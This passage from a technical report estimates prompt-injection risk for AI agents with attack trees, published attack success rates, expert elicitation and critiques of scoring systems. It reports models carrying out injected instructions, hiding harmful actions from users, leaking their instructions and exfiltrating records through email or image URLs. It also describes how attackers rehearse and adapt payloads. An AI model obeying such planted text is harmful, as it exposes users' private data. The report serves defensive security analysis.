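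If the minimum is treated as a probability, it is an upper limit on how often all the steps succeed, however they depend on each other. The minimum is exact if all the other steps succeed whenever the least likely one does, while the product is exact if the steps are independent. If an analyst doesn't know which of these cases is closer to the truth, the minimum is the more cautious estimate.

### Values that nobody knows exactly

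Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, explain why leaf values are so uncertain: statistics on attackers are hard to get, and the field changes so fast that past data soon loses its use. The simplest response is to give each leaf a range. Raising the probability of any attack step can't lower the probability of the root, so the analyst needs only two calculations, one with all the low values and one with all the high ones. (For a defense it is the other way round, since a better defense lowers the result.)

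Suppose the probability of setup on the issue route stays at 1, while the probability of retrieval is between 0.3 and 0.7, compliance between 0.001 and 0.1, and action between 0.6 and 0.9. One attempt then succeeds with a probability between 0.00018 and 0.063. Over a hundred independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is between about 2% and more than 99%, a range so wide that it is nearly useless as a forecast.

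A sensitivity analysis, which changes one leaf at a time and records how far the root moves, shows where better data would help. On a single route, doubling any leaf doubles the result, so the most uncertain leaf can change the result most. Compliance varies by a factor of 100 here, retrieval by 2.3 and action by 1.5. If the company can measure only one of them, it should measure compliance.

A range treats all the values inside it alike. A fuzzy number gives each possible value a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. These degrees aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. In an example that Dang and colleagues use, one quantity is probably 3 (confidence 1) but may be 2 (0.4), and another is probably 5 (1) but may be 6 (0.6). If these are the hours that two steps take, a total of eight hours can be $3+5$ or $2+6$. Each combination gets the lower of its two confidences, so the first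 gets 1 and the second gets 0.4. The total gets the higher of these, which is 1. By the same method, seven hours gets 0.4 and nine gets 0.6.

The method works on trees without shared leaves. Suppose two routes share a step that takes either one hour or three, and their other steps take five and four hours respectively. The second route is always faster, so the fastest time is either five or seven hours. But a calculation that handles the routes separately can use one hour for the shared step on the first route and three on the second, which gives an impossible fastest time of six hours. Dang and colleagues show that fuzzy numbers break the algebraic rules behind the usual corrections for shared leaves, and leave the problem to future work.

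Sometimes the available data doesn't match the leaves. In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) note that analysts may have figures only for higher nodes, or figures that contradict each other. An attack success rate from an injection test covers compliance and action together, so it belongs on a node above both leaves. With the values above, it would be 0.016. Their method accepts values at such nodes, as well as extra relations between steps. For example, an analyst might state that a model is at least as likely to follow instructions in a readme as in an issue, without putting a number on either.

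### Which conclusions survive bad numbers

Suppose the company is choosing between a filter that stops 90% of payloads and a reviewer who stops 60% of harmful actions. The table shows the probability that one attempt on the issue route succeeds, using the low, middle and high values from above.

| Defense | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00018 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| Reviewer | 0.000072 | 0.0032 | 0.0252 |
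| Filter | 0.000018 | 0.0008 | 0.0063 |

The filter ranks above the reviewer even though their ranges overlap, because both ranges depend on the same unknown values. Whatever those values are, an attempt is four times as likely to succeed against the reviewer as against the filter. On a single route, the ranking of defenses depends only on how much each one stops.

Accepting issues only from trusted authors leaves the readme route open, and turning off the documentation search leaves the issue route open. To choose between these two defenses, the company needs to know which route is more likely to succeed, but not by how much. The change to the token always ranks first because it reduces the attack's probability to zero, whatever the other values are.

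A wrong assumption about independence can reverse a ranking of defenses even when errors in the leaf values can't. In the earlier example, an attacker sends one payload a hundred times, and 2% of payloads always work unless blocked. If a filter catches 90% of attempts at random, even when the payload is the same, a working payload will almost certainly get through, so the attacker's chance of success stays close to 2%. If a reviewer instead always recognizes the harm from 60% of payloads and never from the rest, the attacker's chance is about 0.8%. The reviewer is then more than twice as effective as the filter, despite its lower catch rate.

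The numbers are least reliable for deciding whether a defense is worth its price. Suppose a leak would cost the company $1 million, the filter costs $20,000 a year, and one attacker makes a hundred attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, the filter cuts the yearly risk from 55% to about 8% and saves about $475,000 a year on average. But if the attacker sends the same payload every time, the model may always follow it or never follow it, and the filter may always catch it or never catch it. In that case the filter cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 0.2% and saves $18,000 on average, which is less than it costs.

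## How likely is the model to comply?

The company's analyst made up the 2% for compliance, the leaf with the widest range. The analyst could look for a better number in the attack success rates that testers have published for dozens of models. A published rate can replace the 2% only if the testers measured the same event and used attacks like the ones the company will face.

### What the testers counted

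InjecAgent is a 2024 benchmark of 1,054 test cases. GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of them, according to Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). The instructions were always in the result of the agent's first tool call. GPT-4 is long out of date, but testers still usually put the instructions where the agent is sure to encounter them.

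In *LivePI*, Zhao and colleagues tested more of the attack. Their agent had a working email account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and it had to fetch the payload itself during a task. For goals with an outside effect, they checked whether the email had been sent or the money had moved. Overall success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these came from single runs and had no confidence intervals. When they added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules for tool calls, the rate for GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to zero. They had written some of the rules for the dangers in their own test, so the zero doesn't carry over to other settings. The model was the same with and without these defenses, so neither figure describes the model alone or belongs on the compliance leaf.

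A much larger set of attacks comes from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Participants wrote their payload into a marked gap in a prepared transcript, so retrieval was certain, and the model then took one turn. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

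In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. The right figure for the company's tree is 16%, because posting private code in a public comment exposes it even if the agent tells the user.

The closest match to the compliance leaf is a Google DeepMind test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It looked only at the model's next turn after reading the payload, and counted a success if the model requested exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, with the right arguments. The calls were harmless and unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a blood pressure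 reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model that has accepted an injection may still refuse an obviously harmful action, so their success rates could be higher than those for a payload that asks for private code.

### One model, six rates

The six published figures for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, differ by a factor of more than 100. Three come from the contest. The other three are Anthropic's own results for coding tasks, with an automated attacker that adapts to the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results.

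| Measurement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts by contest participants | 0.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten any model in the contest | 2.5% |
| Automated attacker, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Automated attacker, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% |
| Automated attacker, a hundred attempts | 63.0% |

Most of the spread comes from the number of attempts. A leaf for "this issue makes the model comply" needs a rate per attempt, while a leaf for "the attacker eventually makes the model comply" needs one of the higher figures. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate per attempt would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rise is slower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts also succeeded less often in the contest than independence would predict. Participants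 made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or some 324 per scenario. At a 0.5% success rate, independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13 of 37 (35%). They spread their attempts unevenly, which may explain part of the gap.

The value of the company's filter depended on whether a payload that works once keeps working, and the contest also provides some evidence on this. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For these models, it is therefore more accurate to assume that a payload either always works or never does than to assume that attempts are independent.

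This matters most for an attacker who can rehearse. Anyone can pay to use the same commercial model and, if the repository is public, copy the agent's workflow file. An attacker could try payloads in private until one works and then file a single issue, whose chance of success might be nearer to 50% than to 0.5%. The attacker can also rehearse on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their collection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%, but attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

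### Attackers who adapt to the defense

In most benchmarks, the testers fix the payloads before they know which defense they will face. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker revise payloads against twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues note that the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses.

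The gap isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model protected by several common defenses. The most successful fixed attack against each defense succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack in 41.8%. Even this comparison may overstate the difference, because the paper tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 picked as vulnerable. The paper's own defense, which trains the model to check each action against the user's task, kept the success rate of all six kinds of adaptive attack below 10%.

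How well an attacker adapts depends on their tools. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best payloads, with up to 320 queries to the target model per scenario. They varied the model that ran the attacking agents and switched off all defenses outside the target model. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
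|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks immune to the weaker attacker but complies with the stronger one in a third of the scenarios. Attackers also did better when they could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios starting with no stored strategies, and in 95% with them. An attacker who has already attacked other companies would have the same advantage.

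These percentages come from unusually good conditions for the attacker, who gets a score after every query. In a separate comparison, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defenses switched on. They also used a different attacking model, a budget of 25 queries, and scenarios from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office tasks. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%), compared with 99% for the same target in the table. Because all these conditions changed at once, the comparison doesn't show which of them lowered the success rate.

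Defenses that don't rely on the model's judgment may hold up better. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against fixed rules about what the agent may do. With a small open model, it reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the rules in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tried just one such attack, written by hand, and they say the result doesn't establish that these defenses hold up better in general. If they do, the value of the action leaf will hold up better against a clever attacker than the value of compliance.

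### How deep in the task the payload sits

Rashidi tested whether an attack's success depends on when the agent reads the payload. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and worked through 20 scenarios that each called for three tools in a row. The attack success rate was 60% with the payload in the result of the first tool call, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and zero in the fourth and fifth.

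In Rashidi's breakdown of the failures, the agent had usually finished before it reached the payload, so this does not necessarily mean that the model becomes more careful as it works.

| Tool call with the payload | Runs that reached it | Runs that complied | Compliance once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
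| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the drop in attack success between the first and second tool calls comes from retrieval. Compliance may also decline with depth, but seven runs are too few to tell. In the tree, a payload in the second result gets 0.35 for retrieval and 0.57 for compliance, which multiply to the measured 20%. An analyst who assigned the 20% to the compliance leaf and kept 0.35 for retrieval would count retrieval twice and get 7%.

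A repeat of the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no successful attacks at any depth. Resistance again explains only part of this result, because the model often answered without calling enough tools to reach the payload.

Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, since two thirds of the successful attacks came from there. But the experiment placed the same number of payloads at each depth, whereas an attacker who knew that the agent cleans only the first result would target a later one.

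### The kind of injection

A benchmark can be large and still test few kinds of attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe an injection by its answers to nine questions:

- Does the system trust the source of the payload?
- Does the attack come in one payload or several?
- Can the user see the payload?
- Can a person read it without decoding or translating it?
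- Does it take effect only under a stated condition?
- Is it meant to change the agent's memory or settings?
- Is it about the same topic as the user's task?
- Is it meant to change which actions the agent takes, or only their content?
- Is it meant to leave the user's own task intact?

Each question has two answers, so there are 512 possible kinds. Chang and colleagues included a question only if the answer affects which defenses can work. For instance, a person who reviews the page can't catch a payload that is hidden from view.

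They then classified the attacks in nine benchmarks. One benchmark has 208,095 attacks, but all belong to four scenarios. Each pair of the nine questions has four possible combinations of answers, which makes 144 combinations in total. Nineteen of these appear in none of the benchmarks, and 15 of the missing combinations pair the less common answers to both questions.

A model that resists a set of attacks can still fail against rewritten versions of them. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 40 cases from AgentDojo, having chosen it partly because it resisted all 40. They then had another model rewrite the attacks so that each took effect only under a certain condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action. Without any added defense, Luna failed in 17.5% of the rewritten cases. One defense that had stopped all the original attacks let through 20% of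 the rewritten ones.

The same small model carried out eight (19%) of the 43 real attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. An analyst who had relied on the AgentDojo cases would have entered zero for its likelihood of complying.

The attack in Invariant Labs' test shows how specific the match has to be. Chang and colleagues classify it as a single visible, readable payload from an untrusted source. It stays on topic, changes the agent's actions and leaves the user's task intact. The rewritten AgentDojo attacks also stay on topic but don't have the same effect on the agent's actions, so the 17.5% figure doesn't apply to the company either.

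### Other people's attacks and last year's models

A benchmark's overall rate depends on its mix of cases, which the testers choose, often based on what is easy to build. In *LivePI*, the 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 combines 100% for group chat, 50% for links to code repositories, 2% for email, and zero for local files and public web posts. An attacker will use the most effective channel available, so the relevant rate is not the average but 100% for someone who can post in the group chat, or 2% for someone who can only send email.

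The attackers differ as well. Contest participants, who competed for $40,000 in prizes, saw the whole transcript and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone planting a payload on a website usually has neither advantage. Most of the models that Nakibly and Babo tested followed none of the attacks from GitHub. A rate measured with skilled contestants is too high for that kind of attacker and may be too low for one who spends weeks on a single company.

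Even a well-chosen attack success rate becomes outdated when the company changes models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on each model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. By the fall of 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those low rates come from reusing old attacks. A new attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models, in 34% of scenarios.

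A rate can also become outdated while the company's model stays the same, because attackers get new models too. In the Google DeepMind test, the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was either 24% or 66%, depending only on which Gemini model did the attacking.

Gray Swan deals with this by repeating its contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a model from the company Reflection, lists five further rounds between the start of 2026 and August. It also describes a new three-week competition against finished commercial agents. Its results would cover the agents' own safeguards as well as the model, so they would belong on a node above those for compliance and action.

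### Asking experts instead

Engineers who lack data on rare failures often ask experts to estimate probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for attacks on computer networks by criminals using AI. They didn't study prompt injection, but they faced the same problem of turning benchmark scores into probabilities for the steps of an attack.

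The researchers modeled nine kinds of attack. For one of them, ransomware against a small company, they approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated each factor in the model, such as the chance of getting into the network, assuming the criminals' AI could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make about 50 estimates, and the process took weeks or months. Software turned the answers into probability distributions and drew samples from one expert at a time, so that a pessimistic expert's estimates stayed together.

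For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware case, which human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Agreement with people is a weak test of accuracy because nobody knows the true values.

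The human estimates also had problems. Experts have reason to give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave a value three times lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

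To combine the steps, they multiply the probabilities. They don't assume that the steps are independent. Each estimate is the chance that a step succeeds given the AI's benchmark score and the success of the step before it:

$$P(\text{attack})=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{i-1},B),$$

where $s_i$ is success at step $i$ and $B$ is the score. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on one earlier step is enough, because the attack needs all of them. That is correct if a step can succeed only after every earlier step has succeeded, as with the four stages of an injection. It can fail for steps that may succeed separately. For alternative techniques that an attacker can try together, they do assume independence, which would be wrong for two payloads aimed at the same model.

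Murray and colleagues rejected attack trees as "the wrong level of abstraction". They argue that a tree describes one particular network, for which there is little data, and that experts can't supply a number for every leaf. The company's tree is small enough for experts to do so, but it describes one particular agent, for which there is no published data.

Expert judgment helps least with the compliance leaf, because the company can measure compliance. Experts could help more with setup and retrieval, because testers arrange those steps in advance. They could also judge how far the company's likely attackers fall short of contest winners. The most useful part of the method is that each estimate depends on a benchmark score. When a new model comes out, the analyst can look up its score instead of calling the experts back.

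### What to write on the leaf

A measured rate can't serve as a single probability of compliance, but it can support an upper bound, a range or a ranking.

Dziemian and colleagues' rates average over every participant's failed attempts, so they don't limit how often the best participant could succeed with a payload that works. The paper calls them an upper bound on a model's single-turn vulnerability because the participants knew so much, but a model could be more vulnerable than that. A better bound comes from many attempts by the strongest attacker available, such as the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon. It holds only for the kinds of attack tested, and only until a stronger attacker appears. The only bound that always holds is 1, which Willison in effect assumes. With that value, one attempt on the company's issue route succeeds with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, and only defenses at other stages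 can lower this figure.

The range should run from the success rate of an attacker who guesses to that of one who has rehearsed the attack. For Claude Opus 4.5, now a year old, that is about 0.005 to 0.5 for a single attempt. Both ends are five times higher than in the range the analyst made up, so the ratio between them is the same. A separate leaf for each kind of attacker would make the tree more informative than an average of the two.

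Rankings are the most reliable result, as long as the differences between models are large. In the contest, the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of Google DeepMind's targets against every attacker, and Gemini 3.6 Flash was always far behind it. The order of models with similar results can change. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash swap places in the table above, and in *LivePI* GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GLM-5 on email but better on local files. The company can use such results to avoid a weak model for its triage agent, but not to choose between two similar ones.

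The company can also test its own agent, with its own tools and issues, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that payloads like the ones it tried succeed less than about 1% of the time.

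## Published attack trees and graphs of AI systems

An analyst who can't test an agent must get leaf values from other sources. In published attack trees and graphs of AI systems, the values come from the researchers' own judgment, ratings of known software flaws, success rates in other papers, or a program that drafts and scores the trees automatically. None of the researchers tested their tree or graph against attacks that someone else had chosen. Readers can therefore check whether each one is consistent and fits the evidence on injection, but not whether it predicts attacks.

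### An analyst's ratings for OpenClaw

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models OpenClaw, the assistant that Zhao and colleagues tested. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small online booking service gives OpenClaw instructions through Telegram, a messaging app. The agent also answers customers' emails, runs shell commands, and can read and change the database of customers, bookings and invoices.

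The trees have four levels. The root is a harm to the business, such as the theft of customer records. The second level contains the objectives, all of which the attacker must reach, here manipulating the model and sending the data out. Each objective has techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and each technique has vectors, which are concrete ways to use it in this system, such as a support email with a payload in the attachment. The analyst chooses the harms before drawing any tree. Van hamme and colleagues listed seven assets, asked how it would hurt the business if someone stole, altered or blocked each one, and identified nine harms. They rated the impact of eight as High.

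To rate a vector's likelihood, the analyst combines two judgments. One compares the attacker's ability with the skill that the vector requires, and the other estimates how likely the vector is to succeed against the defenses in place. An objective takes the highest rating among its vectors, and the harm takes the lowest rating among its objectives:

$$L(\text{harm})=\min_{o}\,\max_{v\in o}L(v).$$

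Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3. The risk is the likelihood multiplied by the impact, so it runs from 1 to 9.

In the most detailed case, a malicious customer who wants other customers' records sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent follows the instructions, looks up the records with a shell command and sends them out.

| Defenses | Manipulating the model | Sending the data out | Risk |
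|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, list of permitted email recipients, cleaning of replies | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox cuts shell commands off from the network, but OpenClaw's email tool runs outside it. The agent can also put the records into the URL of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app loads the image without a click. The risk therefore stays at 9 until the developer limits whom the agent can email and strips such URLs from its replies. The rating for manipulating the model never changes, because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

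The sandbox result is convincing and does not depend on measured rates. Its cause is the same as in the coding company's tree, where blocking web requests still let the attacker publish in a comment.

The drop to 3 is more doubtful. The attacker is a customer, and the agent's job includes replying to customers, so the list of permitted recipients would have to include the attacker's address. Van hamme and colleagues note in an appendix that the browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither a recipient list nor cleaner replies would stop the agent from opening a web address that contains the records. Under their rule, one vector that remains High would bring the risk back to 9.

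The risk of 3 also assumes that sending the data out takes at least moderate skill, although the paper describes this attack as needing little more than a convincing message. In the paper's tables, if an unskilled attacker can use a vector, its likelihood is at least Moderate however well the defenses work, and the risk would then be 6.

Another of their trees covers agent error, which the company's tree left out. It replaces "manipulating the model" with "the model makes a mistake". For example, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that cancels the paid ones too. The risk is 6, and it falls to 3 if the agent can only read the database. Van hamme and colleagues write that read-only access removes the harmful action, but their scale has no rating below Low, so a defense that makes a harm impossible scores the same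 as one that makes it unlikely. Read-only access would also have stopped the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which it could still do under their other suggestion, having a person confirm each change.

They ran no attacks on the deployment. They acknowledge that the ratings rest on expert judgment and that the minimum-of-maxima rule may understate the risk when several moderately likely paths exist. As a partial remedy, they advise looking at all feasible vectors as well as the easiest one.

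### Scores borrowed from software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate software flaws, on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) applied it to attack-defense trees of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians using medical records and outside sources. They drew one tree for interfering with treatment, one for leaking records and one for making the system unavailable. Each path is a sequential AND of a precondition that gives the attacker a foothold and an execution step that exploits it.

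They score the steps with the part of CVSS that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

$$E=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI.$$

The four factors represent where the attacker must be (attack vector), whether the attack depends on special conditions (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required) and whether a user must act (user interaction). Easier attacks have larger factors. An attack over the internet with low complexity, no account and no user interaction scores $8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.85\times0.85\approx3.89$, the highest possible value. High complexity lowers the attack complexity factor from 0.77 to 0.44.

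To score a leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published software flaw that resembles the step and copy its values. An OR node takes the highest score among its children, and both kinds of AND take the lowest. At the root they add an impact value, which is 3.6 for each of their three goals, and round up.

A defense changes one or more of the factors. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login raises the privileges an attacker needs. The table shows the results for prompt injection aimed at interfering with treatment.

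| Defenses | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tie sessions to users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Harden every precondition | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Add guardrails for prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Harden every precondition and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Adding human approval to the hardened preconditions does not change the path's score, because that score is the lower of two and the preconditions already score 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because it can help buyers avoid paying for a redundant control. Its reliability depends on the minimum rule, which ignores every step except the hardest.

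Against indirect injection, the guardrails would be a better defense than hardening the five preconditions. Those preconditions are a hijacked account, an infected computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key and intercepted web traffic, and someone who plants a payload on a web page that the assistant consults needs none of them. Hardening all five would leave that attacker's score at 3.89, while the guardrails would lower it to 2.22. The tree ranks hardening higher because it places direct and indirect injection under the same preconditions and gives both the same score.

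A companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), describes indirect injection more accurately. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the attack requires a system that uses outside sources without sanitizing their content. The attacker hides an instruction in a trusted source, and the assistant might then recommend a drug that harms the patient. They score risk as likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores $4\times5=20$, but the likelihood of 4 comes from direct injection, which they consider the easiest route. They had not yet asked outside experts to review the ratings.

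The factors also represent guardrails crudely. In the CVSS model, a guardrail raises the complexity of execution from Low to High. This multiplies the score by about 0.57 no matter how many payloads the guardrail stops, and a second guardrail of the same kind does not lower the score further.

### How another route lowers the score

One rule in the CVSS model gives a result that can't be right. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that a difficult foothold makes the next step difficult too, so they replace the execution step's complexity with the most common complexity among the preconditions, choosing High if there is a tie.

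Suppose there is one precondition with low complexity and a score of 2.84. The execution step needs an ordinary account, as in an example in the paper, and also scores 2.84. The path then scores 2.84. Now suppose the analyst discovers another way to get a foothold, with high complexity and a score of 1.62. The OR node still gives 2.84 for the preconditions, because the attacker can use the easier one. But one Low and one High make a tie, so the complexity of the execution step becomes High and its score falls:

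$$E(V^*)=2.84\times\frac{0.44}{0.77}\approx1.62,\qquad E_{\text{path}}=\min(2.84,\,1.62)=1.62.$$

The score has dropped from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker has only gained an option they are free to ignore. Blocking the harder route would raise the score again, so a defense could appear to increase the risk.

The same could happen in the full case study, where four of the five preconditions have low complexity and one has high complexity. If a more thorough analyst added three high-complexity ways to get a foothold, there would be four of each. The path's score would then fall from 3.89 to 2.22, and the overall CVSS score from 7.5 (High) to 5.9 (Medium).

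The tie rule errs toward underestimating the risk because High complexity lowers the score, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call the rule "conservative". Their worked example contains a tie, with one precondition of each kind, although they describe it as "tie-free". A simple fix would be to score each precondition together with the execution step it leads to and take the highest result, which would keep the example's score at 2.84.

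Even without this problem, the scores distinguish few attacks. Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this partly to having chosen only attacks that are serious and easy to reach over a network. They also say the version of CVSS they used can't properly represent behavior such as endless loops between agents and tools. They recommend using the scores to compare defenses, but warn that equal scores don't mean equal risks.

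They had hoped that scoring whole paths would solve the problem that CVSS scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models, a finding they cite from Bahar and Wazan's *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024). Bahar and Wazan also tried a more detailed method, the OWASP Risk Rating, on eight prompt injection attacks, using language models as assessors. The overall scores ranged from 1.9 to 4.4. Each of the eight likelihood factors, rated from 0 to 9, varied by at most two points, while some impact factors varied by four. The method therefore separated the attacks more by the damage they would do than by how likely they were to succeed.

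### Rules written for known attacks

An attack graph generator combines general rules with facts about a system, so it could in principle find attacks that its developers hadn't thought of. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, a network analysis program, to applications made up of several AI agents. The analyst specifies which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass data to each other, which connect to the internet, what model each one runs on and which guardrails are missing. Under one of the added rules, an agent counts as vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, its model has a known weakness to a particular attack, and nothing cleans the input.

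MulVAL's public database of flaws had no equivalent for language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. Its 44 records cover 37 model versions and come from three papers and the group's own attacks. Each record describes an attack, the model it worked on, the tools involved and, where known, the attack success rate. One record lists a 64% success rate for a poisoned document used against a small Llama 3 model.

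A software flaw is normally present in every copy of a given version, so a record of it applies to any machine running that version. A record of a payload's success generalizes less well. The absence of a record is even weaker evidence, since 44 records can cover only a tiny share of the attacks on 37 models.

The program scores a path by multiplying the values of the conditions at each rule. When several rules lead to the same result, it takes the highest value. This avoids the main weakness of taking the minimum. But the paper reports no score for either of its two case studies, and the printed database record for one of their attacks has no success rate.

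The first case study is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The attacker adds a sentence to the user's request that recommends a blog for local advice. The research agent opens the blog and reads hidden text praising a restaurant the attacker chose. The last agent then adds the restaurant to the user's itinerary.

The other is an email assistant in which an orchestrator directs four agents that fetch, categorize, prioritize and answer messages. In the first email, the attacker threatens the categorizing agent with termination and tells it to include its full instructions in its output. The assistant sends these instructions back to the attacker in a reply. The attacker then sends a second email, disguised as an urgent work request, asking for a search of the mailbox for confidential messages. The agent that answers emails runs the search and replies with the results.

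Gandhi and colleagues carried out both attacks themselves, wrote rules for these scenarios, and then generated the graphs. They concluded that MulVAL had "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths". This result was almost guaranteed, because the rules were written for the same attacks. The exercise shows that MulVAL's language can express such attacks, but not that the program would find one the researchers didn't know about.

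The rules follow the two attacks so closely that they exclude simple variations. In the email case, the rules let the assistant leak messages only if it has first leaked its instructions, so an assistant that never revealed its instructions would look safe in the graph. Leaking the instructions helped the attacker plan, but the email asking for confidential messages could have worked without that step, just as one planted issue was enough in Invariant Labs' test.

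The graph also puts the start of the attack in the wrong place. Its rule for prompt injection starts the attack at the orchestrator, because that agent receives the user's request, but the malicious email enters from the mail server through the agent that fetches messages. If a developer sanitized only the user's requests, the rules would no longer derive any attack, even though the email would still arrive.

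The two general rules given earlier for infected agents and poisoned places would produce both variations, but also many attacks that rarely work.

### Trees drawn by AI agents

Writing rules or trees by hand takes time and expertise. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services in which AI agents create attack trees from an application's source code. One agent summarizes the application, another proposes threats, and others draw an attack tree for each threat. A separate program matches every step to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, by comparing the wording of their descriptions. Another agent then proposes countermeasures. People can correct the results at three points in the process.

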